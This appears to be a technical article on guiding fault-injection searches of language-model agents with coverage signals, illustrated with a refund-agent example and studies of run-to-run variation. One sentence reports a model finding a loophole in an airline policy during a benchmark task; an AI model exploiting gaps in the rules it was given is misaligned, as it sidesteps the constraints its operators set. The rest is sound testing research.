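# Coverage signals from language-model agent trajectories for guiding fault search

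## How a coverage-guided search for faults works, and what an agent run records

Fuzzing tests software by running it on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input reached, keeps the inputs that reached new parts, and alters those to make its next inputs. The best-known coverage-guided fuzzer is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which volunteers now maintain in an extended version called AFL++.

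In a language-model agent, a model that generates text picks an action, such as searching a database or sending an email. Ordinary code carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which picks the next one. The tools can time out, return stale data or stop halfway, and a tester can inject such faults on purpose to see how the agent responds. A coverage-guided search could vary the faults and keep the variations that led to new behaviour, but it needs a definition of "new". Conventional fuzzers use branches, the points where a program's code goes one way or another. For agents, no measure is clearly best. The candidates are tool-call sequences, environment states, error-handling branches in the code around the model, plan changes, and behaviour categories that a second model assigns as judge.

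### A program that crashes on one word

*Greybox Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook The Fuzzing Book, runs two fuzzers on a function that accepts a short string and crashes only on "bad!". The function checks the characters in order, starting with "b", and moves to the next one only if the current one matches. Both fuzzers start from the harmless input "good" and mutate inputs by inserting, deleting or altering random characters.

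The fuzzer without feedback tried 30,000 inputs and never got past the second check. The coverage-guided fuzzer repeatedly chose an input from its collection, mutated it, ran the function on the mutant, and compared the statements executed with those already recorded. It kept the mutant if its coverage was new. After 30,000 inputs, it had reached the fourth check, and its collection held four strings.

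| Input kept | Characters matched | Check that stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| good | none | first |
| bo | b | second |
| baof | b, a | third |
| bad4u | b, a, d | fourth |

None of these strings caused a crash, and the run ended with one character left to match. But "bad4u" is a far better starting point than "good" for finding "bad!", which is why The Fuzzing Book likens the kept inputs to "bread crumbs or milestones".

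Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017) calculate the advantage in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, using almost the same function with four-character inputs. Suppose each mutation picks one of the four positions at random and overwrites it with one of 256 possible characters. The chance of turning "bill" into a string that starts with "ba" is 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024. An event with probability *p* on each try takes 1/*p* tries on average, so this step takes about 1,024 mutations. The other three steps take the same number each, for a total of roughly 4,000. A tester who generates whole strings at random has to get all four characters right at once, which takes about 256⁴ tries, or some 4 billion.

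So keeping the intermediate inputs replaces a product with a sum. The figure of 4,000 assumes that the fuzzer allocates its mutations efficiently. A fuzzer that tries a fixed 65,536 mutations on every kept input needs about 262,000, still a tiny fraction of 4 billion.

How much feedback helps also depends on the program's structure, because feedback helps when what it measures changes on the way to the failure. If the function compared the whole string with "bad!" in a single step, a partly correct string would reach no new branch. The fuzzer would then discard it and be back to guessing.

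Even for conventional programs, fuzzers define "new coverage" differently. The textbook fuzzer keeps an input if the complete set of statements it executed differs from every earlier set. AFL is more selective. AFL++'s *Technical "whitepaper" for afl-fuzz*, an older design document that its maintainers now mark as outdated, describes how AFL records each move from one block of code to the next as a pair. An input counts as new if it adds a pair that no earlier input produced, or if it moves the count for a known pair into a different coarse range. For example, a loop that runs twice instead of once counts as new, but one that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not.

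Fuzzers use this coarse measure because the number of possible paths multiplies with each choice. Ten independent yes-or-no choices in a program give 1,024 possible combinations but only twenty individual outcomes. A fuzzer that treated every combination as a discovery would keep many inputs with no important differences. Agents have the same problem, and it is probably worse for them because they can reach the same result by many slightly different routes.

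### The same loop around an agent

In the agent version, the search makes a mutated fault by changing the type, place, timing, duration or content of an injected fault. The corpus is the set of faults the search has kept as starting points. One execution is a whole agent run, from the user's request to the final answer.

A tester might make the booking tool of a flight-booking agent time out on its first call. The agent tries again and succeeds. That retry did not occur in the baseline run, a run of the same agent on the same task with no fault injected, so the search keeps the timeout as a starting point for new variants, even though it caused no failure. In one variant, the timeout lasts for three calls. In another, it arrives just after the airline has stored the reservation, so the same retry books the customer twice.

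Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used a loop of this kind in *VeriGrey*, where tool-call sequences guide a search for security failures in agents. Injecting ordinary tool faults requires some extra code. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, a review of how to test and debug agents, that current agent frameworks rarely provide a way to inject them.

Each run gives the search a trajectory, the full record of messages, tool calls with their arguments, tool results and the final answer. Huo and colleagues divide each step into the model's reasoning, the response or action it proposed, the concrete action that followed, and the observation that came back from the environment. An agent fixing a bug in a software project often takes more than 40 steps, and the trajectory of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models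 process), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

The other half of the system is the scaffold, the ordinary code around the model that parses its output, runs tools, retries and stops. Some papers call it the harness. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open-source agents, with codebases ranging from about 13,000 lines for SWE-agent, which fixes reported bugs, to 851,000 for OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant. Unlike the model, the scaffold has branches that a standard tool can count.

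Much of the trajectory takes almost no extra work to record, because the scaffold already has to pass tool results and earlier messages back to the model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, notes that for Anthropic's API the record is the list of messages at the end of the run. Teams do not always keep this record in a usable form. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* that users of Anthropic's research agent complained that it missed readily available information. The developers could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, poor choice of sources or failing tools until they added tracing to the live system. If a scaffold keeps no log of its tool calls, a thin wrapper around each tool will produce one.

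Other parts of a run need more work:

- Scaffold branches call for a separate coverage tool. Xiong and colleagues used the coverage package for Python and the coverage providers in Vitest, a testing framework, for TypeScript. The tester also needs access to the source code.
- Environment state, the contents of the files, databases and services that the agent can change, lies outside the conversation altogether. The tester has to take a snapshot after the run and compare it with an earlier one.
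- Plan changes and behaviour categories do not appear in the log as such. Someone, or some program, has to infer them from the text.

### New is not the same as failed

A coverage signal is a rule that turns a run's trajectory into one or more discrete items, which together are the run's signature. A run counts as new if its signature contains an item that no earlier run produced. A separate check, the oracle, decides whether a run failed.

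Conventional fuzzers check for faults separately from coverage. In the algorithm that Böhme and colleagues give for AFL, the fuzzer first checks whether a mutated input crashed the program. If it did, the fuzzer adds the input to a list of crashes. If not, the fuzzer checks whether the input's coverage is interesting enough to add it to the queue for further mutation. AFL++ saves queued inputs and crashing inputs in separate folders. The oracle requires no extra work here, because the operating system detects when a program crashes.

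Agents seldom crash when they fail, and a failed run can end with a fluent but false message. In Anthropic's example, the agent ends by saying that the flight is booked, but the real outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database, so an oracle for this task has to query the database. A coverage signal might query the same database to check whether the run produced a state that no earlier run had, which doesn't determine whether that state is correct.

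Deciding what is correct can be hard. Huo and colleagues observe that the same request may have several acceptable answers, so an oracle has to accept legitimate variation and still catch real errors. Written rules can also give the wrong verdict. In one benchmark task about booking a flight, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result, and the benchmark marked the run as a failure.

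A weak oracle especially harms a guided search, and a good coverage signal cannot make up for it. AFL saves any crash it detects, whatever the crash's coverage. But if an agent fails silently and the oracle misses the failure, the search either keeps the run only for its new coverage signature or, if the signature is familiar, discards it.

### Cost, stability and prediction

A coverage signal for agents needs three properties. It should be easy to extract, so that getting a signature from a run takes little extra time, money or engineering. It should be stable, so that repeating a run with nothing changed rarely produces a new signature. It should also be predictive, so that faults that produce new signatures lead to failures the search has not yet found more often than faults picked without the signal do. Branch coverage in ordinary programs does well on the first two, but all three are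 harder to achieve with agents.

An agent run takes far more resources than a fuzzer's run of an ordinary program. The textbook fuzzer completed its 30,000 runs in 0.36 seconds. *The afl-fuzz approach*, a guide to AFL++, gives 500 executions a second as the ideal and warns that jobs will take very long below 100. Zhang and colleagues limited each of their searches to 100 agent runs. AFL++ at its ideal speed completes that many executions in a fifth of a second.

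At the odds in the "bad!" example, 1 in 1,024 per mutation, a budget of 100 runs would give about a 9% chance of taking even one step towards the crash. For a search to get through all four steps in 100 runs on average, each mutation would need about a 1 in 25 chance of success. A fault search on agents therefore can't rely on blind mutation, or on a signal that wastes many of its runs.

Fuzzer developers already measure stability, which is how consistently the same input produces the same trace. AFL++ displays it as a score, and most programs get 100%. According to AFL++'s guide, when the score drops far enough, the fuzzer has difficulty separating meaningful effects of a mutation from "phantom" ones. The usual causes are threads that run in varying order, leftover files, or features that are random by design. In an agent, the decisions themselves vary because a language model normally samples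 its output, so two runs of the same task can use different tools in a different order even without a fault. A signature that is new only for this reason is a case of false novelty, and a search that counts it as a real discovery will fill its corpus with faults that had no effect.

AFL checks whether a trace is stable by running each newly kept input several more times, which takes a conventional fuzzer a few milliseconds. In a search limited to 100 agent runs, five repeats for each of twenty discoveries would use every run. Checking stability leaves fewer runs for the search itself, so a signal that needs few repeats is much more useful than the resources it uses per run suggest.

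Sampling also makes the oracle's results harder to interpret. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. When such an agent fails after a fault such as a timeout, the fault may not have caused the failure, so the tester needs to know how often baseline runs fail.

The most important test of a coverage signal is whether it predicts faults, and the evidence for this is thinner than fuzzing's reputation might suggest, even in the AFL design document. In a trial on GNU patch, a utility that applies changes to files, fuzzing without guidance reached 265 branch pairs. Guidance by single code blocks raised that to 1,130, guidance by pairs to 2,070, and AFL's full method to 2,597. The effect is large, but the trial measured success in nearly the same unit that guided the search. A second trial, with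 simpler mutations and a valid starting file, also counted distinct crashes. AFL's full method found one, and the other approaches found none.

New code branches may be an even less reliable guide to faults in agents. In the "bad!" function, every new branch is a condition for the crash. Zhang and colleagues argue that this link is much weaker in an agent, because its distinct behaviours come from the neural network and not from the surrounding code. For example, reading a file and overwriting one may run the same lines of scaffold code, but only overwriting can destroy the user's work. This is a fair objection to using code branches alone, but experiments are needed to show whether any other signal predicts failures better.

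Huo and colleagues conclude that "no widely accepted adequacy standard exists for agent testing", meaning that testers have no agreed rule for deciding when a set of tests has exercised an agent enough. Developers instead rely on unusual cases they happen to think of, samples of trajectories, and failure thresholds that each project sets for itself. The lack of a standard is not due to neglect, since testing accounted for the largest share of contributions in the 355 papers on engineering agents that Ge and colleagues reviewed. Huo and colleagues suggest measuring coverage over tool use, trajectories, memory and side effects on the environment, but they leave the formal definition open. They add that any such measure must allow for randomness, since a single run may not show how an agent usually behaves in a given situation.

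## The five signals defined and worked through on one task

Before a search program can use any of the five signals, someone has to decide details that their names leave open, such as whether a call that timed out counts as a call, or whether two $30 refunds with different reference numbers count as the same refund. Most of these choices come up in a small customer-service task.

### A refund and two faults

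A customer bought a kettle for $30 and a clearance lamp for $50 on order 1042, and wants the whole $80 back. The shop's support agent has four tools: `find_order`, `get_policy`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. The last paragraph of the refund policy excludes clearance items. In the baseline run, the agent looks up the order, reads the policy, refunds $30 for the kettle, and emails the customer to explain why the lamp doesn't qualify.

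Under fault A, `issue_refund` times out just after writing the refund to the database. The agent gets no confirmation and calls the tool again with the same arguments, so the customer receives $60. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) injects this kind of fault into simulated services, along with a matching fault in which the timeout comes before the write and the agent gets the same error.

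The retry does harm only if the tool pays out every time the agent calls it. Li's own refund tool is idempotent, meaning a repeated call has no further effect. A uniqueness constraint in a database can give the same protection, as in *UndoBench* (2026), where one blocked the second attempt at a database migration.

Under fault B, `get_policy` returns only the first part of the policy, with no error message. The clearance exclusion is missing, so the agent refunds all $80. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes faults like this, where a call succeeds but returns wrong content in the right format, from faults that show the agent an error message. An agent could realistically carry on after such a fault. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents that received partial or malformed data repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs.

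Fault B also depends on the refund tool not enforcing the shop's rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) calls such tools policy-permissive and gives the example of an airline tool that checks whether a reservation exists, then cancels it even if the fare rules forbid that. If `issue_refund` checked for clearance items itself, it would reject the $80 refund with an error, and the agent could then correct its mistake.

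### Tool calls at four levels of detail

The tool-call signal comes in at least four versions:

- **Tools used:** each tool name that appears in the run is one item.
- **Consecutive pairs:** each tool name together with the next one is one item. A tool followed by itself counts as a pair.
- **Name sequence:** the complete list of names, in order, is a single item.
- **Sequence with arguments:** the complete list is again a single item, but each name comes with its arguments in a standard form.

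The baseline run has four tools, three pairs and one name sequence. Fault A adds a second `issue_refund` straight after the first, which produces a new pair and a new name sequence. Fault B changes only the arguments, from $30 to $80, so the tools, pairs and name sequence stay the same.

The versions differ enormously in how many items they can produce.

| Version | Possible items with four tools | Items in the baseline run |
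|---|---|---|
| Tools used | 4 | 4 |
| Consecutive pairs | 4 × 4 = 16 | 3 |
| Name sequences of length *L* | 4ᴸ, so 256 for four calls and 1,048,576 for ten | 1 |
| Sequences with arguments | No fixed limit | 1 |

The baseline run has already used all four tools, so a search guided by tools used can't count any later run on this task as new. The baseline leaves 13 pairs unseen, so a search guided by pairs can keep at most 13 more runs. The number of possible name sequences has no practical limit, and each of the 100 runs in a budget like that of Zhang and colleagues could have a different one. Including arguments multiplies the possibilities again, since a refund of anything from one cent to $80 gives 8,000 versions of the same four calls.

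A signal that is too coarse soon stops rewarding any runs, while one that is too fine rewards every run. An overly fine signal therefore works like the unguided fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues built for comparison with VeriGrey, which kept every mutated input.

VeriGrey combines several levels. It keeps an input if it produces a new sequence of calls. When it later selects that input, it allows one mutation each for a new tool, a new transition between calls and a new sequence. If it compares only tool names, fault A would get two mutations and fault B none. But VeriGrey's logger includes the arguments in each call's label, so if it compares whole labels, the $80 refund counts as new.

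The log also depends on when and where the wrapper records calls. VeriGrey's wrapper records each call before running the tool. A wrapper that waited for the result could lose the call that timed out, and fault A would then look like the baseline. Some client libraries retry automatically after a timeout. If the retry happens below the wrapper, the log contains one refund call while the service has received two.

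Pairs need markers for the start and end of the run. Without them, an agent that gave up after reading the policy would produce only the pair `find_order`, `get_policy`, which the baseline already contains. The markers add eight possible pairs, one from the start to each tool and one from each tool to the end.

Signals that depend on call order can also count unimportant differences as new coverage. If an agent reads the policy before looking up the order instead of after, the run is not importantly different, but it produces a new name sequence and new pairs. *AgentSkiller* (2026), which generates and checks training tasks for agents, allows independent calls to appear in any order when it compares a run with a reference solution. A coverage signal could ignore these differences by sorting independent calls into a fixed order, but someone would first have to decide which calls are independent.

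Arguments are harder to standardise. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents recovering from half-completed code in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. They used three ways of comparing arguments to check how many of 132 harmful writes would match an earlier successful call.

| Form | What it compares | Harmful writes matched |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | All arguments except login details, with fields sorted | 100 |
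| Lenient | The same, without six flags that leave the target object unchanged | 104 |
| Identifiers | Only fields naming the object, quantities and amounts | 118 |

Their aim was to recognise repeated operations, but a coverage signal requires the same choice. The identifiers form matched an agent's repeated saves of the same address under new names, but it also treated any two new addresses as the same because it ignored the name and the street. One of the flags that the lenient form drops empties the shopping cart before adding an item, and that flag caused the damage in three of the harmful writes.

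For the refund agent, a reasonable form keeps the order number and the amount but drops the email text. The model words the email differently from run to run, so keeping the text would make almost every sequence new.

### Environment state

The environment-state signal is based on what the calls changed, not on the calls themselves. One version reduces the entire state to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and treats each distinct hash as an item. The other compares the state with a copy from the start of the run and treats each change as an item.

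Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, give formulas for the second version. For a table *T*, the symbol \ means "rows in the first copy but not in the second":

- Added rows: *T*(after) \ *T*(before).
- Deleted rows: *T*(before) \ *T*(after).
- Modified rows: all pairs (*x*, *x′*) with the same primary key but different contents. The primary key is the column that identifies a row.

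If a program applied the first two formulas to whole rows, it would list a modified row as an addition, a deletion and a modification. It should therefore compare only keys when looking for additions and deletions.

In the baseline run, the agent adds a $30 refund and an email. Fault A leads to two $30 refunds and an email, and fault B to an $80 refund and an email. But the raw tables also contain clock times and perhaps random reference numbers, so two runs with identical behaviour can leave different data. The tester has to put the state into a standard form, a process called canonicalisation:

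1. Copy every table that the agent's tools can change, before the test system deletes it.
2. Remove timestamps and other columns that vary for no relevant reason.
3. Remove random identifiers, or replace them with stable labels so that links between tables survive.
4. Sort the tables and rows, keeping duplicates.
5. Hash the result, or compare it with the standard form of the starting state.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) uses much the same procedure to measure the damage that agents do to business databases, but simplifies it by keeping the identifiers and matching rows by primary key. This was possible because only clock times varied when Khurdi ran the same actions on five fresh copies of the database. Where identifiers are random, the tester can compare records by content, as AgentSkiller does.

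Comparing by content can miss fault A, whose two refund rows differ only in their reference numbers and times. Without those columns, the rows are identical, and a program that stores them as a mathematical set, which holds each element only once, merges them. The double refund then looks the same as the baseline. The program has to count copies, so that "order 1042, $30, twice" remains different from "order 1042, $30, once".

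Some random values are less obvious than a timestamp. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed recorded agent code in AppWorld with two ways of controlling the random-number generator. In four cases, the printed outputs and verdicts matched but the hashes of the database rows did not. Password-reset codes were among the fields that differed. A search using those hashes would have counted the difference as a discovery, even though the agent's behaviour could not have changed because the code was a fixed recording.

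A snapshot can also miss real changes. An early version of Trofimov and Novikov's snapshot program skipped large tables, so every comparison of shopping carts came out empty. Even in their final sample of 200 failures, the snapshots did not show an apparently completed write in 51 cases, and in 49 of those the request had reached the server. Khurdi found that the test system's database interface silently returned only the first 100 rows of a query unless the query set its own limit. Some state is never stored in a table. Liu and Lu note, for example, that AppWorld keeps its list of logged-out access tokens in memory.

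Each column the tester ignores is another place where faults can go undetected. *IBLTs Measure Before They Decode* (2026), a paper on checking whether databases agree, lists common ways to relax the comparison, such as rounding numbers or comparing only the beginning of long fields. Each one hides some real differences by design. If a tester of the refund agent dropped the amount column, it would miss fault B.

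Extraction is quick. Khurdi copied 18 tables with 10,633 rows in 0.304 seconds, a small fraction of the time an agent run usually takes. At that speed, a tester can take a snapshot after every write as well as one at the end. The extra snapshots help catch mistakes that the agent later repairs. If it notices the second refund and deletes the record, the final state matches the baseline, but an intermediate state does not. Li still counts this as a duplicate, and keeps a ledger of every effect, including those the agent later reversed.

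### Scaffold branches, plan edits and judged behaviour

For scaffold branches, each item is one outcome of one decision in the scaffold's code. Suppose the refund agent's scaffold makes four yes-or-no decisions after each reply from the model:

- Does the reply contain a tool call?
- Are the arguments valid?
- Did the tool time out?
- Has the run reached its step limit?

That gives eight possible outcomes. The baseline run produces five of them, because the agent's earlier replies contain tool calls and its closing message does not. Fault A adds a sixth, the timeout. Fault B adds none, because a shortened policy is still valid text. In real scaffolds, many such conditions depend on what the model generates, as Xiong and colleagues describe.

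Fault A triggers the timeout branch only if the tester injects it in the right place. If the injector breaks the connection, the scaffold's own timeout code runs. If the injector instead replaces the tool's result with a message that mentions a timeout, the scaffold passes that message to the model as a normal result. The model receives much the same text either way, but the branch signature changes only in the first case.

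A plan edit is a change to the agent's stated list of steps, such as adding, removing or reordering a step. Some agents keep a to-do list, and a program can compare successive versions. The refund agent might begin with "look up the order, check the policy, refund what qualifies, email the customer". Under fault A, it might insert "try the refund again", which the program would record as one added step of type "retry". Under fault B, the shortened policy gives the agent no reason to change its list.

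Marking a step as finished shouldn't count as an edit, or every successful run would be full of edits. The program also has to reduce each step to a type, so that "try the refund again" and "reattempt refund" count as the same edit. Both rules assume that the agent keeps a list. If it only mentions its intentions in passing, a second model has to extract the subgoals, and that model's mistakes become part of the signal. An agent can also call `issue_refund` again without changing its list, and then the plan signature for fault A is the same as the baseline's.

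For judge-assigned categories, a judge model reads the trajectory and picks one or more labels from a fixed list. The definition has to specify the list, the judge model and its instructions, and any other evidence the judge receives. The list should be fixed because a judge that can invent labels may give the same behaviour a different label each time.

Existing work offers several lists of agent behaviours. The *FAMA* framework (2026) sorts the failures of tool-using agents by cause, including actions that the policy forbids, misread tool results and requests that the agent abandons halfway. Trofimov and Novikov divide harmful actions into duplication, destruction and wrong changes. Fault A's second refund is a duplication, and fault B's refund is a wrong change. Li uses eight categories for what an agent does after a fault, such as retrying blindly, checking before a retry or asking a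 human. Li's program assigns these categories by applying fixed rules to the tool calls, so a judge model may be unnecessary for behaviour that leaves a clear pattern in the log.

To catch Fault B, the judge needs the full policy from a source other than the trajectory. The trajectory contains only the shortened policy that the agent saw, which gives the judge no basis for flagging the refund.

A list of failures also makes the coverage signal overlap with the oracle, because labeling a run "performed a forbidden action" already classifies it as a failure. Such labels can help a search find different kinds of failure, but they can't guide it to the first one. Labels such as "retried without checking" can apply to both successful and failed runs, so they can show progress toward a failure before one occurs.

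### The three runs side by side

In the table below, F, P, R and E stand for `find_order`, `get_policy`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`. "Same" means the run adds no item that the baseline lacks.

| Signal | Baseline run | Fault A: refund written, then timeout | Fault B: shortened policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools used | F, P, R, E | Same | Same |
| Consecutive pairs | FP, PR, RE | Adds RR | Same |
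| Name sequence | F P R E | F P R R E | Same: F P R E |
| Sequence with arguments | R for $30 | R for $30, twice | R for $80 |
| Final environment state | One $30 refund, one email | Two $30 refunds, one email | One $80 refund, one email |
| Scaffold branches | Five outcomes | Adds the timeout outcome | Same |
| Plan edits | None | Adds a retry step | Same |
| Judge category | Routine refund | Retried without checking | Forbidden refund if the judge has the full policy, otherwise same |

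Fault A changes almost every signal, while fault B changes only those that include the content of the agent's actions. This difference is partly due to the choice of task. If the order had contained only the lamp, the baseline agent would have refused the refund and gone straight from the policy to the email. Fault B would then have added a refund call, and even the coarsest signal would have changed.

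Fault A is also harder to find than its column suggests. Suppose the search has already tried Li's twin fault, in which the tool times out before writing the refund. The agent retries as it does under fault A, but here the retry is correct and the customer receives $30. When the search then tries fault A, it gets the same calls, arguments, scaffold branches and plan edit. Of the signals computed without a judge, only environment state differs. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs in twelve types of task. In each pair, the first call that would change something returns an ambiguous reply, and the change has happened in one case but not in the other.

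A search guided by tool calls would therefore discard fault A as familiar unless the oracle caught the second refund, which oracles don't always do. Trofimov and Novikov cite a study, Rubicon, which found that the scoring program of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, accepts a duplicated refund.

Environment state does best in this example, but a worked example can't show that it would do best in a search. A tester could just as easily construct harmless runs that change the state, such as one that issues a refund to a gift card at the customer's request.

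### How complete a test suite is, and whether a run is new

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for checking whether an agent has got worse after an update, defines coverage differently, as five numbers between 0 and 1 that each describe a whole suite of tests.

| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| Tool | Tools used ÷ tools available |
| Path | Distinct paths observed ÷ estimated number of possible paths |
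| State | 1 − *e*^(−*s*/*λ*), where *s* is the number of distinct simplified states observed and *λ* is the number expected for that type of agent |
| Boundary | Extreme parameter values tested ÷ extreme parameter values identified |
| Model | Language models tested ÷ language models the agent should support |

A path is the sequence of actions in a run, with the tool used at each step. "State" refers to the agent's position in the workflow, its variables and a hash of the recent conversation, rather than the state of the environment.

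Nobody can count all the possible paths, so Bhardwaj estimates the total with a method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. If the tests produced *d* distinct paths, of which *f*₁ occurred once and *f*₂ occurred twice, the estimate is *d* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). If many paths occurred only once, many more probably remain unseen.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the five parts, (*C*₁ × *C*₂ × *C*₃ × *C*₄ × *C*₅)^(1/5), so it is zero if any part is zero. Bhardwaj prefers this mean to an ordinary average because it penalises imbalance.

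The three refund runs use all four tools, so tool coverage is 1. If only tool calls are compared, the runs follow two paths, one taken twice and the other once. The estimated total is 2 + 1/2 = 2.5 paths, so path coverage is 2/2.5 = 0.8. Suppose the runs also reached six simplified states where ten are typical, tested one of four extreme values, and used one of two intended models. The other three signals are then 0.45, 0.25 and 0.5, and the overall score is about 0.54. An ordinary average would be 0.60.

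Now suppose that in a fourth run the agent reads the policy, refuses the refund and sends the email, a path that no earlier run took. The suite now has three paths, two of which occurred once. The estimated total rises to 3 + 4/2 = 5, and path coverage falls from 0.8 to 0.6. With the other parts unchanged, the overall score drops to about 0.51. Bhardwaj acknowledges that path coverage can fall temporarily like this. The drop makes sense for a measure of completeness, because a new path is evidence that the tests have missed more than they seemed to. A search that kept only the runs that raised the score would discard this run.

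Other parts of the score can't change during a fault search. The baseline run already brings tool coverage to 1, and changing a fault doesn't affect which language models the tester has tried. AgentAssay does use its scores to guide testing, but at the level of whole tests. It finds the part of the score furthest below its target and generates a test to improve it, for example one that requires an unused tool. That could help a tester choose tasks before a fault search begins.

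The search needs only the simpler rule that a run is new if it adds an unseen item. The refusal is new under this rule because it contains the unseen pair `get_policy`, `send_email`.

Many measures of completeness can supply items for such a rule. For example, *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) measures the percentage of a system's agents, permitted and restricted tool connections, and delegation routes that its tests have exercised. A search could ignore the percentage and treat each newly exercised connection as a discovery.

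Bhardwaj also states that if one suite scores at least as high as another on all five parts, it should find at least as many distinct faults on average, "under mild regularity conditions on the fault distribution". The claim depends mostly on those conditions. Pairing a baseline run with fault B gives the same tool and path coverage as pairing it with another baseline run, but only the pair with fault B includes an $80 refund that the shop never allowed.

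## Repeated identical runs: how much apparent novelty is sampling noise

If the refund agent handles order 1042 twenty times with no fault injected, in a few runs it will probably read the policy before looking up the order, or look up the order twice. A search that first encounters one of these routes just after injecting a fault would wrongly attribute it to the fault. A tester can measure this variation by running the same agent on the same task many times without faults and counting the distinct signatures.

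### Ten runs of each task

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a colleague's email address and sending her a message, or calculating the value of a shop's stock. Each model attempted each task ten times, for 1,140 trajectories in total. The ten simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation came from the models. The models ran at temperature 1.0, the default for most providers. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next word.

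For two runs with tool-name sequences *s* and *s′*, Yagubyan's similarity score is:

1 − (edit distance between *s* and *s′*) ÷ (length of the longer sequence)

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. The refund agent's baseline run, F P R E, and its run under fault A, F P R R E, differ by one insertion, so they score 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Tool-sequence similarity is the average score over all pairs of runs (45 pairs for ten runs).

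Argument consistency compares the calls at the same position in two runs. If *f* and *f′* are the sets of argument names and values in the two calls, the score is:

|*f* ∩ *f′*| ÷ |*f* ∪ *f′*|

The overlap between two calls is the number of entries they share, divided by the number that appear in either. A refund of $30 on order 1042 and a refund of $80 on the same order share one entry out of three, the order number, and score 0.33. The overall figure is the average score over all pairs of runs and all the steps that both runs reached.

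| Model | Tool-sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Distinct sequences in ten runs | Identical final texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 | 7.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 | 1.4% |

Overall, tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the agents' final messages matched exactly, so a signature that included the final message would be new almost every time.

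Suppose a search had started from one of these runs and counted each new sequence as a discovery. Over the other nine runs, it would have made between 0.6 and 2.3 false discoveries on average, depending on the model, without a single fault.

Repeated runs also differed more on four deliberately vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". Sequence similarity was 0.79 and argument consistency 0.52 on these requests, compared with averages of 0.89 and 0.72 on the other tasks.

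### Variation and failure

Yagubyan also scored each run for correctness, with a program that checked for the required tools, the key arguments and a complete answer. Model-task combinations with a sequence similarity of at least 0.90 were correct 90.2% of the time, against 61.2% for the less consistent ones. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with correctness. The models worded their searches differently or wrote dates in another format, but these differences rarely affected whether a run was correct.

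A signature still needs to include some arguments, because in fault B the refund amount is the only thing wrong with the tool calls. Yagubyan's result covers runs without faults, where an unusual argument is usually a harmless rewording. Such rewordings are another reason to compare only amounts and order numbers.

The link between sequences and correctness is also weaker than it looks. The scoring itself creates part of the link, because an agent that skips a required tool gets both an unusual sequence and a wrong result. Hard tasks could also cause both variation and failure.

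In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, ten times each. The average number of distinct action sequences per question ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Answers were correct 82–87% of the time on questions with at most two sequences, and 41–65% of the time on those with four or more. Among the easy questions alone, this gap shrank to 16.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and it vanished for Claude. Question difficulty explains much of the link between varied sequences and wrong answers, though probably not all of it, so an unusual sequence in a baseline run is only weak evidence of a problem.

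### From three steps to forty

The main limit of Yagubyan's study is that the tasks are short. Even the hard ones took an average of only three tool calls. One of the main findings, that 60% of first divergences occurred in the first two steps, is therefore less striking, because many runs had hardly any later steps in which to diverge. Early divergence seems to occur in longer tasks too. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues on 500 software tasks, in which repeated runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

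Another limit is that all six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents revise web applications, repeated its evaluation three times for several recent models. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and about 0.025 for its Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. But these are final grades over 32 applications, and very different trajectories can earn the same grade. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about an experiment in which closely matching scores showed that the scoring was stable, but not that the agent was.

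Yagubyan tested only one temperature and one system prompt, and real tools whose results change would add variation that the simulated ones left out.

The longer a run is, the less likely an agent is to repeat its usual action sequence exactly. Suppose an agent takes its usual action at each step with probability 0.95, whatever happened before. It would follow the usual sequence throughout a three-step run with probability 0.95³ = 0.86. For a 40-step run, which is an ordinary length for a bug-fixing agent, the probability falls to 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.13, so 87% of such runs would depart from the usual sequence.

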